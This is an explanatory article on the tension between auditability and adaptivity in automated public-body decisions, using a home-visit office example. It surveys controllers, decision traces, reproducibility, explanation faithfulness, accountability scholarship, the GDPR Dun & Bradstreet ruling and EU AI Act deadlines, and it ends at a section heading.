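# Auditability and adaptivity in automated policy decisions

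## What are auditability and adaptivity in an automated policy decision?

An automated policy decision is a public body's decision that a computer system makes or prepares. Tax authorities use such systems to pick returns for audit, immigration services use them to grant or refuse visas, and welfare agencies use them to decide who receives aid. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish what a system did, by what procedure, and on what grounds. Adaptivity is the degree to which a system's decisions change in response to new conditions or data.

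Auditability and adaptivity each cover several things, and how far they conflict depends on what changes in the system and what the outsider wants to know. Many writers treat them as opposed. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) describes a "persistent trade-off" between them in elderly care, where a policy fixed in advance is easy to trace but cannot react, while a system that learns can react but people cannot trace its decisions to explicit rules.

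### One office, four controllers

In engineering, a controller is the part of a system that turns observations of a situation into a decision or setting. Mathematically, it is a map $\pi$ from a state $x$ to an action $a$, so $a = \pi(x)$. Suppose an office can make 100 home visits a week and has 2,000 older people on its list. The state is everything the office has on file about those people on Monday morning. The action is a list of at most 100 people to visit.

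The office could use a written threshold. A person gets three points for having left hospital within the last 14 days, two for living alone, and one for each unanswered phone call this month, up to three. Anyone with five points or more qualifies, and if more than 100 people qualify, those who have waited longest since their last visit go first. Mrs Lind lives alone, left hospital nine days ago and missed one call, so she has six points and qualifies. This is a rule-based controller, which means that people wrote down its conditions and formulas and others can read them.

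A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. For example, the office could use five years of its own records to fit a risk score that estimates each person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 30 days. It would then visit people with a score above 20 per cent, highest first, until it had no visits left. Only the score is learned here, since a person chose the 20 per cent cut-off.

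Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding actions that lead to good results over time. The office might deduct a point for every emergency admission in the months that follow. Unlike the risk score, the trained controller, called a policy, can reflect how much a visit would help each person. Someone at very high risk may gain nothing from a visit, while someone at medium risk gains a lot. Learning this requires exploration, which means visiting some people who don't currently look like the best choice, partly to see what happens. A bandit algorithm is simpler. It repeatedly chooses among a few options (a nurse, a volunteer, a phone call) while learning which works best, and in its basic form it ignores how today's choice affects next month's situation.

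Or the office could give the files to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, and ask it for 100 names with a reason for each.

### Three kinds of adaptivity

A week later, Mrs Lind's discharge is 16 days old. Her points fall from six to three and she no longer qualifies, although the rule has not changed. All four controllers respond to the current state under a fixed procedure in this way, so "rule-based" does not mean "static".

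Adjusting a rule's parameters is a different matter. Write the controller as $a = \pi(x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside it, such as the threshold of five. Suppose that 160 people qualify week after week in winter. The office could add a clause: raise the threshold by one when more than 150 people qualify, lower it by one when fewer than 70 do, and never go below four or above six. (The formulas in Zhong and colleagues' simulated care home move a visit threshold in a similar way, by small capped steps.)

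Control engineers have worked with this distinction for decades. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes an adaptive regulator as two loops. The inner loop acts on the process using its current parameters, and the outer loop estimates how the process behaves and resets those parameters. The outer loop need not run all the time. In auto-tuning, an operator switches it on and disconnects it once performance is satisfactory, and the regulator then runs with fixed parameters. Åström's 2020 lecture *Adaptive Control* lists another variant, gain scheduling, in which the parameters depend on a direct measurement of the surroundings. The office would be using gain scheduling if it set a threshold of six in weeks with frost and five in other weeks.

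In continued learning after deployment, the outer loop keeps running, and results determine its updates to values that nobody specified in advance. For example, the office might refit its risk score to the latest admissions every Sunday, or the reinforcement-learning policy might update after each visit.

The distinction between fixed and adaptive rules is less sharp than it looks. A threshold that moves by formula is a fixed rule if the current threshold counts as part of the state, and even a learning algorithm is a fixed map from the whole history of its data to the next action. In practice, the rules differ in how much an outsider needs to reconstruct one decision. For the plain points rule, Monday's files are enough. For the moving threshold, the outsider also needs the threshold in force at the time. For the self-refitting score, the outsider needs either a stored copy of that week's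 version or every observation that went into it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that source code and data are not enough to replicate the behaviour of "online" learning systems, which can update after each decision, because one must also know how and when the systems interacted with their environment.

### Four parts of auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards set beforehand. By this definition, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both qualities help an auditor. The paper uses "transparency" to mean that information about a system is available, and "explainability" to mean that people can understand how it works. An auditor may act for a forum, meaning the person or body to whom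 a decision-maker must answer, such as a court or a parliament. A forum can want four things, and an office may be able to supply only some of them.

Auditability can require an accurate record of a decision. This stored record, called a trace, includes the decision's inputs, the system version, the steps taken and the output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, would start the record much earlier, with the people who commissioned the system and the engineers who built it. Under their approach, the office would keep the Monday print-outs and also the minutes of the meeting where 14 days was agreed.

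A complete record can still be false. A clerk might log "no answer" without having dialled. Every field would be filled in and the arithmetic would be right, but the visit would go to the wrong person. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, with one defect in each version. A standard format check caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others, and an untrue record could pass every automatic check in the study. Protection against tampering does not solve this problem. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tests six audit properties separately. Liu links log entries so that later alterations show, and re-runs the recorded actions, but concedes that none of this establishes that the recorder was honest.

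Reproducibility is a separate property. Kroll and colleagues call for procedural regularity, which means that the office applies the same rule in every case, settles the rule before it knows whose cases will come up, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. Lotteries make this harder. If 130 people tie for 100 visits and a computer draws lots, a second run gives different names, and an official could secretly repeat the draw until a friend is chosen. So Kroll and colleagues also require that no interested party can control the random inputs.

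A language model can rank the same cases differently each time it is run. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models compare pairs of households using real assessments for homelessness services in St. Louis, built a full ranking from the answers, and then repeated the process. The correlation between two runs of the same model on the same files ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Rankings based on the official questionnaire scores varied only in how ties were broken, and their correlation stayed above 0.98 however the researchers broke them. The models were small (seven and eight billion parameters) and are now old, and each run seems to have drawn its own random sample of pairs, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. An office would still have to run this test before letting a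 model choose between applicants.

Some of that scatter comes from the deliberate randomness with which language models pick words. An operator can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order changed with the number of requests the server handled together. In a close case, then, whether Mrs Lind gets a visit might depend on how busy the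 server is.

With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that such a replay is valid only on the same type of processor with the same software versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that nothing fundamental prevents engineers from making large models exactly reproducible, and that seems right. An office can freeze and replay even a very complicated model.

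It may then reproduce Mrs Lind's refusal exactly without knowing how her file led to it. To know that, it needs a readable procedure. An interpretable model is small or simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a model "simulatable" when a human can work through it, and stresses that no family of models is inherently simulatable. A neural network with a handful of hidden nodes can be simulatable, while a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) is not. By the same standard, a risk score with four weights is as readable as the points rule, and the points rule would stop being readable if it grew to 400 conditions, each added after a complaint. Publishing the source code of a learned controller helps little, as Kroll and colleagues observe, because the code shows the learning method and not the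 rule learned from the data.

When the model is too large to follow, the office can offer a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method or the model itself generates after the decision. Its value depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what produced the decision. For example, a language model may print "lives alone, recently discharged" beside a name even though the length of the file was the deciding factor.

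The last element is the stated ground, the reason given for a rule or decision. Someone who can follow every step may still ask why a hospital discharge should add three points. The answer could be a council resolution, a study of falls after discharge, or nothing at all. Kroll and colleagues treat justifying a procedure as a separate challenge from ensuring its regularity. Brandes, drawing on administrative law, adds that only the reasons the body relied on when it decided should count, since a reader cannot tell a later account from a rationalisation. Technical standards tend to blur the difference between tracing an element and justifying it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) discusses a definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and objects that nothing in a traced record can settle whether an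 element does so. On this count the language model unexpectedly ranks above the points rule, because it supplies a ground for every name, whether or not that was its actual reason, while the points rule has none unless somebody wrote one down when the office adopted it.

### Complexity and change

The usual opposition sets a simple, fixed rule against a complex, changing one, and so bundles two choices that an office can make separately.

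| | Procedure stays fixed | Procedure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to read | Points rule with a threshold of five | Points rule whose threshold moves between four and six |
| Too complex to read | Risk score built from 3,000 decision trees, frozen on the day of approval | The same risk score, refitted every Sunday |

A language model counts as fixed if the office keeps the same version and set-up, and as changing if a supplier replaces the version whenever it likes.

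An inspector who visits the office with the points rule can write all 16 possible inputs on one sheet: discharged or not, alone or not, and zero to three missed calls. Seven of them qualify. The sheet will still be correct next Monday, including for people who are not yet on the list. If the threshold can move, the inspector needs two more sheets, one for a threshold of four points, where nine combinations qualify, and one for six, where four do. The three sheets cover every version of the rule that can occur. Here, change alone makes the rule only slightly harder to audit, because the inspector can also read the limits on the change.

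Nobody can write out the frozen score of 3,000 trees, so the inspector has to test it. Suppose the inspector changes the recorded postcode in 3,000 randomly drawn old files and no decision changes. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of such changes is then below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. On a weekly list of 2,000, postcode could still change the decision for up to two people, and the limit holds only for files like those tested. If the office refits the score every Sunday, the result no longer applies, because the inspector tested a version that is no longer in use. Kroll and colleagues write that for systems that update after every query, any disclosure is "obsolete as soon as it is made". They see much the same difficulty when engineers revise a system by hand.

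The conflict is therefore that the more a procedure changes, or the harder it is to read, the less anyone can conclude about its next decision from an earlier inspection.

A frozen procedure can still be affected by drift, a change over time in the world, the data or the model that makes earlier test results out of date. If the local hospital starts sending people home two days sooner, the inspector can still use the sheet to predict exactly who will qualify for a visit, but an earlier finding that these were the right people to visit may no longer hold. If it doesn't, the office has to change the rule, and somebody has to inspect it again.

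## Who needs to trace a decision, and what for?

An inspector works on somebody's behalf, and different people want different things from an inspection. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough. If the visiting office put its points rule on a website, it would be transparent, but nobody would be responsible for reading the rule or have the power to object. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen can't impose sanctions, but Bovens counts them as forums because they can be very effective in getting people redress. A trace mainly helps the actor inform the forum.

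A public body usually answers to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A council may ask whether home visits are worth their cost, while a court asks whether it was lawful to refuse Mrs Lind, and a nurses' association asks whether the visits met professional standards. The forums in turn face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider can't tell who is responsible for it. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The 14-day limit in the points rule could easily become an orphaned decision if the official who proposed it has retired and a supplier's programmer typed it in.

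Bovens finds three purposes for accountability in the literature: democratic control of the executive, protection against abuse of power, and getting public bodies to learn from their results. He warns that too much emphasis on integrity can produce a proceduralism that makes organisations less reflective and effective. So part of the conflict between auditability and adaptivity is a conflict between the purposes of accountability. For example, a council that wants the office to learn from a bad winter has reason to want the rule changed, while an inspector guarding against favouritism has reason to keep it.

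### What each party does with a trace

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) draw on more than a hundred projects to sort the people around a public-sector model into four groups: developers, senior decision-makers and regulators, officials who act on the output, and the people affected. They list five uses for explanations: debugging a model, deciding whether to trust and adopt it, deciding whether to act on a prediction, choosing which action to take, and recourse, which lets affected people dispute wrong data or change something to get a better outcome. The four groups omit courts and tribunals, and they place auditors with the managers who adopt a system, although part of an auditor's job is to check on those managers.

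Mrs Lind, who now has three points, wants to know whether her refusal rests on a mistake. If she was back in hospital last week and the office has no record of it, she will notice the missing points when she sees her score. She needs an accurate record of her own case, and either a procedure she can follow or a faithful explanation. The system's average accuracy doesn't help her. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that advice on getting a better outcome should be something a person can act on, such as reducing a debt, not becoming ten years younger. Under the points rule, Mrs Lind could get to five points by leaving two more calls unanswered, which is something she can act on.

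The nurse who receives the list has to decide whether to follow it. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for lead hazards in homes. If 5 per cent of all homes have a hazard and 30 per cent of the homes a model flags have one, inspecting flagged homes finds hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but seven in ten flagged homes have no hazard. An inspector who could see why the model flagged each home might drop some of the wrong ones.

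The nurse also has to decide what to do on arrival, and an explanation might help. For example, in a police system that predicts which officers are at risk of misconduct, an explanation that points to a run of stressful call-outs suggests lighter duties. But even a faithful explanation identifies only what raised the score, which may not be what causes the problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues also found no well-designed study with real users that confirmed the value of explanations for any of the five uses.

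An appeal body has to judge whether the first decision was right, so it needs the facts and the legal rules behind it. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers in that period built wrong rules into benefits systems, mostly by mistake or inattention, and that people who lost their benefits struggled to challenge the decisions because no audit trail showed the reasons. Even when a system keeps an audit trail, its design leaves some things out. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that software that guides officials through a decision also shapes the record that a court later reviews. For example, if the office's form has no field for noting that a person sounded confused on the phone, that detail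 won't reach the tribunal.

Auditors read traces in bulk. An auditor might re-run 500 old decisions to check whether the stored version of the system reproduces the recorded answers, and then compare the results across districts. Auditors need complete records and reproducible decisions for this work, but they don't need a reason for every refusal.

A legislature seldom looks at individual cases. It wants to know whether the system carries out the policy it enacted, so it needs a procedure that someone can compare with the statute, and stated reasons for whatever the statute left open. Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. The altered rule may then govern thousands of cases without any elected body having approved it. Anyone can compare the points rule with the council's resolution. With a learned score, councillors can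 examine the training goal and the results, but not the rule that produces those results.

Engineers need the most detail. In the police example, a department decides long after an incident whether it was unjustified. If the training data include the final state of each case file, the model will seem to predict misconduct very well but fail in use, because the field that records the decision is still empty when the department needs a prediction. An explanation that ranks this field as important exposes the error. To fix it, the engineer needs the inputs as they stood when the model made the prediction, the system version and the intermediate steps.

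### Why reasons matter

Citron's argument starts from American due process, under which a public body owes people notice of a decision against them and an opportunity to be heard. To use a hearing well, a person has to dispute a particular fact or the rule the agency applied to it, so she needs to know which facts and which rule produced the decision. If the notice leaves them out, the hearing is of little use, and some people will not ask for one.

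People who do get a hearing face officers who tend to assume that computers don't make mistakes. An expert could explain where the system went wrong, but American courts decide how much procedure a person is due using a cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron expects that providing experts would fail this test because they cost so much. Suppose it costs $200,000 to work out a system's logic, and correcting one wrong decision is worth $500. No single hearing would justify the expense, but correcting the same fault for more than 400 people would.

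One step of this argument does not hold if a tribunal decides afresh whether Mrs Lind needs a visit, because she can then win by proving that she is frail, without knowing how the office scored her. The argument is strongest where the tribunal defers to the original decision or to the computer.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller was concerned with what people can know before a decision is made. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. These include keeping his rules secret, writing rules that nobody can understand, changing them too often for anyone to plan by them, and deciding cases differently from what he announced. Fuller reasoned that law guides people by giving them rules to follow, and that people can only follow rules they know, understand and can expect to last. A score built from 3,000 decision trees and refitted every Sunday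 would not meet these conditions, however accurate it was. Bell (2021) identifies a related principle of administrative law, that officials should judge people individually by announced criteria. Bell argues that AI systems threaten this principle when they are opaque and rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense.

How much people need to know in advance how a decision will be made depends on the decision. A builder needs to know the conditions for a permit before buying the land. Patients don't arrange hospital stays around the visiting office's points, and a tax authority has good reason to stop people from planning around how it chooses which returns to audit.

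Most of the debate about explanation concerns the people who receive decisions, but Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, focuses on those who design the criteria and compares their work to making rules. In a large system, different people set the goals, write the criteria and apply them, and they all depend on one another's explanations. A tool that nobody can understand can interrupt all of these exchanges. Having to give a reason also disciplines the person who gives it. An official who must defend the 14-day limit before the council will probably look up when discharged patients tend to fall, and will find it harder to choose a number just because it suits the budget.

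Yet Strandburg concludes that much of this remains possible with an unreadable model, because its designers can still explain what the tool is for, how they built it and how officials use it. It is harder to judge whether the model's criteria will make sense in unusual cases. For example, a man who has just come home after 30 years abroad might have no medical records. Anyone who reads the points rule can see how it would treat him, but to learn how the 3,000 trees would, somebody has to think of his case and test it.

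### The case for judging by results

All these arguments assume that an official's reasons are worth having, but Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that they are worth as much as people suppose. People often misread their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so part of the judge's reasoning goes unexamined even on appeal. Committees don't reliably fix this, because people accept poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment that Zerilli and colleagues cite, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included the words "because I have to make copies".

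*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes another experiment that writers on this side of the debate use. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and sincerely explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that an investigator can test an algorithm in ways that would be impossible with an official. Nobody can establish what an official would have decided about the same applicant under a different name, because the official remembers the first file and may not know his own motives. With an algorithm, an investigator can change the name and see the result, if the agency has kept the model. The investigator can also examine the training data and what the designers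 chose to predict. The inspector's postcode test on the frozen risk score was a check of this kind.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that such evidence could satisfy much of what public law requires. In their view, an agency gives adequate reasons for using a learned model if it states the goal it trained the model to meet and shows by validation that the model meets it. They expect American courts, which usually defer to agencies on technical questions, to accept this.

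Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that an agency keep producing evidence by having people decide a random set of cases by hand and comparing the machine's results with theirs. Suppose the visiting office withheld 200 of its 2,000 files from the risk score and let nurses allocate a tenth of the visits among those 200. If 9 per cent of the nurses' group had an emergency admission within a month, against 6 per cent of the others, the score would appear to work better than the nurses' judgement. But the margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points, so the office would need several months of results before drawing a conclusion.

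In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) go further and argue that prediction could improve the law itself. At present a lawmaker must choose between a rule such as a speed limit, which is clear but crude, and a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", which suits every situation but leaves drivers unsure what it requires until a court decides. In their scheme the lawmaker sets only the objective, and a predictive system turns it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they call a microdirective. One driver might see a limit of 70 on the dashboard on a wet night, and another a limit of 95 on the same road at noon.

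Neither driver has to understand how the system set the limit in order to obey it. This answers part of Fuller's argument, because people would know exactly what the law required of them when they acted. But a haulage firm working out next year's delivery times still can't plan around limits that its drivers will learn only on the road.

### Is there a double standard?

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that human officials don't meet such a standard either. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain behaviour by physics, by the design of whatever is behaving, or by beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance. If Mary stays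 in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice, and a description of her brain states would not explain it better.

People justify decisions by saying which factors counted, how heavily, and what would have changed the outcome, so Zerilli and colleagues ask for much the same from algorithms. In one example they reproduce, a driver is told that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They want higher-stakes decisions to require more transparency, whether a person or a machine decides. But they think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

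In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, the automatic stability system pushed the nose down, and 189 people died in the crash. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That account leaves out how heavily the design relied on one sensor, which is what engineers most needed to know. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's. This control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what other people decide, so by default they should demand more transparency from the algorithm.

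The crash shows what engineers and accident investigators need. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with what to tell the person affected by a decision, and Mrs Lind would gain little from a diagram of the system's internal workings.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that for some models no explanation in terms of reasons is available. A neural network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as

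$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x$ is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this. A second program can offer a readable approximation, but nobody can check whether it is faithful to reasons that nobody can state. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read in the first place.) Pixels suit the argument unusually well, because a single pixel means nothing to anyone. A welfare office's files contain fields such as age and date of discharge, so an explanation can at least name inputs that people understand, even if the model combines them strangely.

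Peters argues that people and machines are not equally opaque, because people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says she turned an applicant down for lack of experience, her colleagues will object when she hires someone with less experience the following week. In a follow-up to the experiment with the faces, participants who had defended the wrong photograph later chose it when they saw the pair again. An explanation program has no such influence on the model it describes. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation program gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation would stay false until a programmer noticed the error.

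The experiment supports Peters, but awkwardly, because the participants committed themselves to a reason that was false when they gave it. Someone who does this may treat later applicants more consistently, but the first applicant still has the wrong explanation. Peters also acknowledges that he knows of no study that tests which kind of explanation better predicts later decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that they are opaque in a different way. Human failings, Hill argues, are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while models vary with their data and goals, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. The worry grows with adaptivity, since an office that refits its score every week has a new model each week. But the worry is about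 how models behave, so thorough testing might ease it as much as readable reasoning would.

### One case or the whole system

A public body can satisfy some of these demands completely and leave others untouched, because they call for different evidence.

| Purpose | What would serve it |
|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The facts and grounds that produced that decision |
| Planning ahead | A readable rule, published in advance and stable for long enough to act on |
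| Disciplining those who set the criteria | Recorded reasons for the goal, the data and the cut-offs |
| Finding bias or poor results | Tests and outcomes across many cases |
| Repairing a fault | The system's design and a detailed log of the failure |

Contesting a decision, unlike the other purposes of tracing one, requires reasons for the individual case, and statistics can't replace them. Suppose the office proves that 95 per cent of its refusals are right. In a week when it visits 100 people and passes over 1,900, 95 of those refusals are wrong, and Mrs Lind can't use the 95 per cent figure to show that hers is one of them.

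Reasons for individual decisions are just as poor a substitute for evidence about the whole system. Suppose the office visits half as many people in one district as in others of the same size and age. Every refusal letter from that district could show the points added up correctly. Only somebody who compared thousands of files would discover that the local hospital reports its discharges three weeks late, so nobody there gets the three points.

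## What does the law require to be explained?

To contest a decision, a person needs the facts and grounds that produced it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for them when a computer alone has made a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), set out what that phrase demands. (The GDPR calls the organisation that processes the data the "controller", which has nothing to do with the engineering term.)

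### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the case as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

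In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was too little for CK to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of information: the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. She had reason to check it because the score the company had disclosed showed very good credit, although she had been refused a €10 contract on the basis of the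 real assessment. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people understand the reasons for an automated decision well enough to exercise their rights to express their view of it and contest it. CK could therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

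The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, although the Court did not use that term. The company had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why its result differed from the score CK had seen. An accurate account of a different calculation would not meet this requirement. By the same reasoning, neither would a language model's note that Mrs Lind "lives alone" if the decision had depended on the length of her file.

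The Court also ruled that an organisation can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how.

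One way to do this is to show how different data would have changed the result. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find such information transparent enough, but did not require it. The method works even for a model nobody can read. Suppose the visiting office's model of 3,000 trees puts Mrs Lind's risk at 17 per cent, below the 20 per cent cut-off. The office could change the discharge date in a copy of her file, rerun the score and tell her that a discharge six days later would have raised the estimate to 22 per cent and qualified her for a visit.

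Such a statement can be true but misleading. If a different postcode would also have taken her over 20 per cent, an office that mentions only the discharge date has withheld the factor she would most like to contest. The Court did not say which variations an organisation has to report.

### Why a written rule is not enough

The duty concerns the explanation a person receives, whatever kind of controller made the decision. A public body therefore does not satisfy it merely by having or publishing a written rule. If the office sent Mrs Lind only its points rule, she would not know which discharge date it had on file or how many missed calls it had counted. It would have to tell her something like: "We counted three points, two for living alone and one for a missed call. You needed five. If you had left hospital within the last 14 days, you would have had six."

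That explanation takes three sentences because the rule is short. If the rule had 400 conditions, its full text would be as useless to Mrs Lind as a complex formula, and somebody would have to work out which conditions had mattered. A short written rule lets the office explain each decision with little effort and lets her check the explanation by hand.

### Trade secrets

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains that the provision is still on the statute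 book, but Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply it.

Under this arrangement, a judge can also use the list of other people's scores to test the company's account without showing the list to CK, though CK then has to trust the judge's check. A public body that buys its score from a supplier should make sure its contract allows it to give the material to a court.

The right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", which leaves a large gap. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. The right still does not cover decisions in which an official gives the score only modest weight.

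### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers frozen models as well as those that keep learning. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the risk score is an AI system but the points rule probably isn't. Mrs Lind could use the GDPR against either, but the AI Act only against the score.

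The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone ones, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, includes four provisions relevant to tracing a decision.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a welfare score, the article does not say that the log must contain the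 inputs, the version or the intermediate steps, so a lawful log might not be a full trace. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and normally for at least six months.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output. The system must also come with instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions need to describe technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not oblige a supplier to build a model that people can read. In Mrs Lind's case the deployer is the visiting office, so the instructions would go to the office rather than to her.

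Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 gives Mrs Lind herself the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right also covers cases in which an official made the final choice. It applies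 only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

### When these duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex III systems, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13 and 14, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the duties to keep logs and appoint overseers.

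Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the postponement does not affect it. People have therefore had this right, on paper, since the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 August 2026.

It is unclear whom Article 86 helps so far. A lawyer for a public body could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A claimant's lawyer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which anyone can read today. But the public body could also rely on the transitional rules. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by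 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system now in use from Article 86, and a public office that left its scoring system unchanged could wait until 2030 to comply.

### The official who signs

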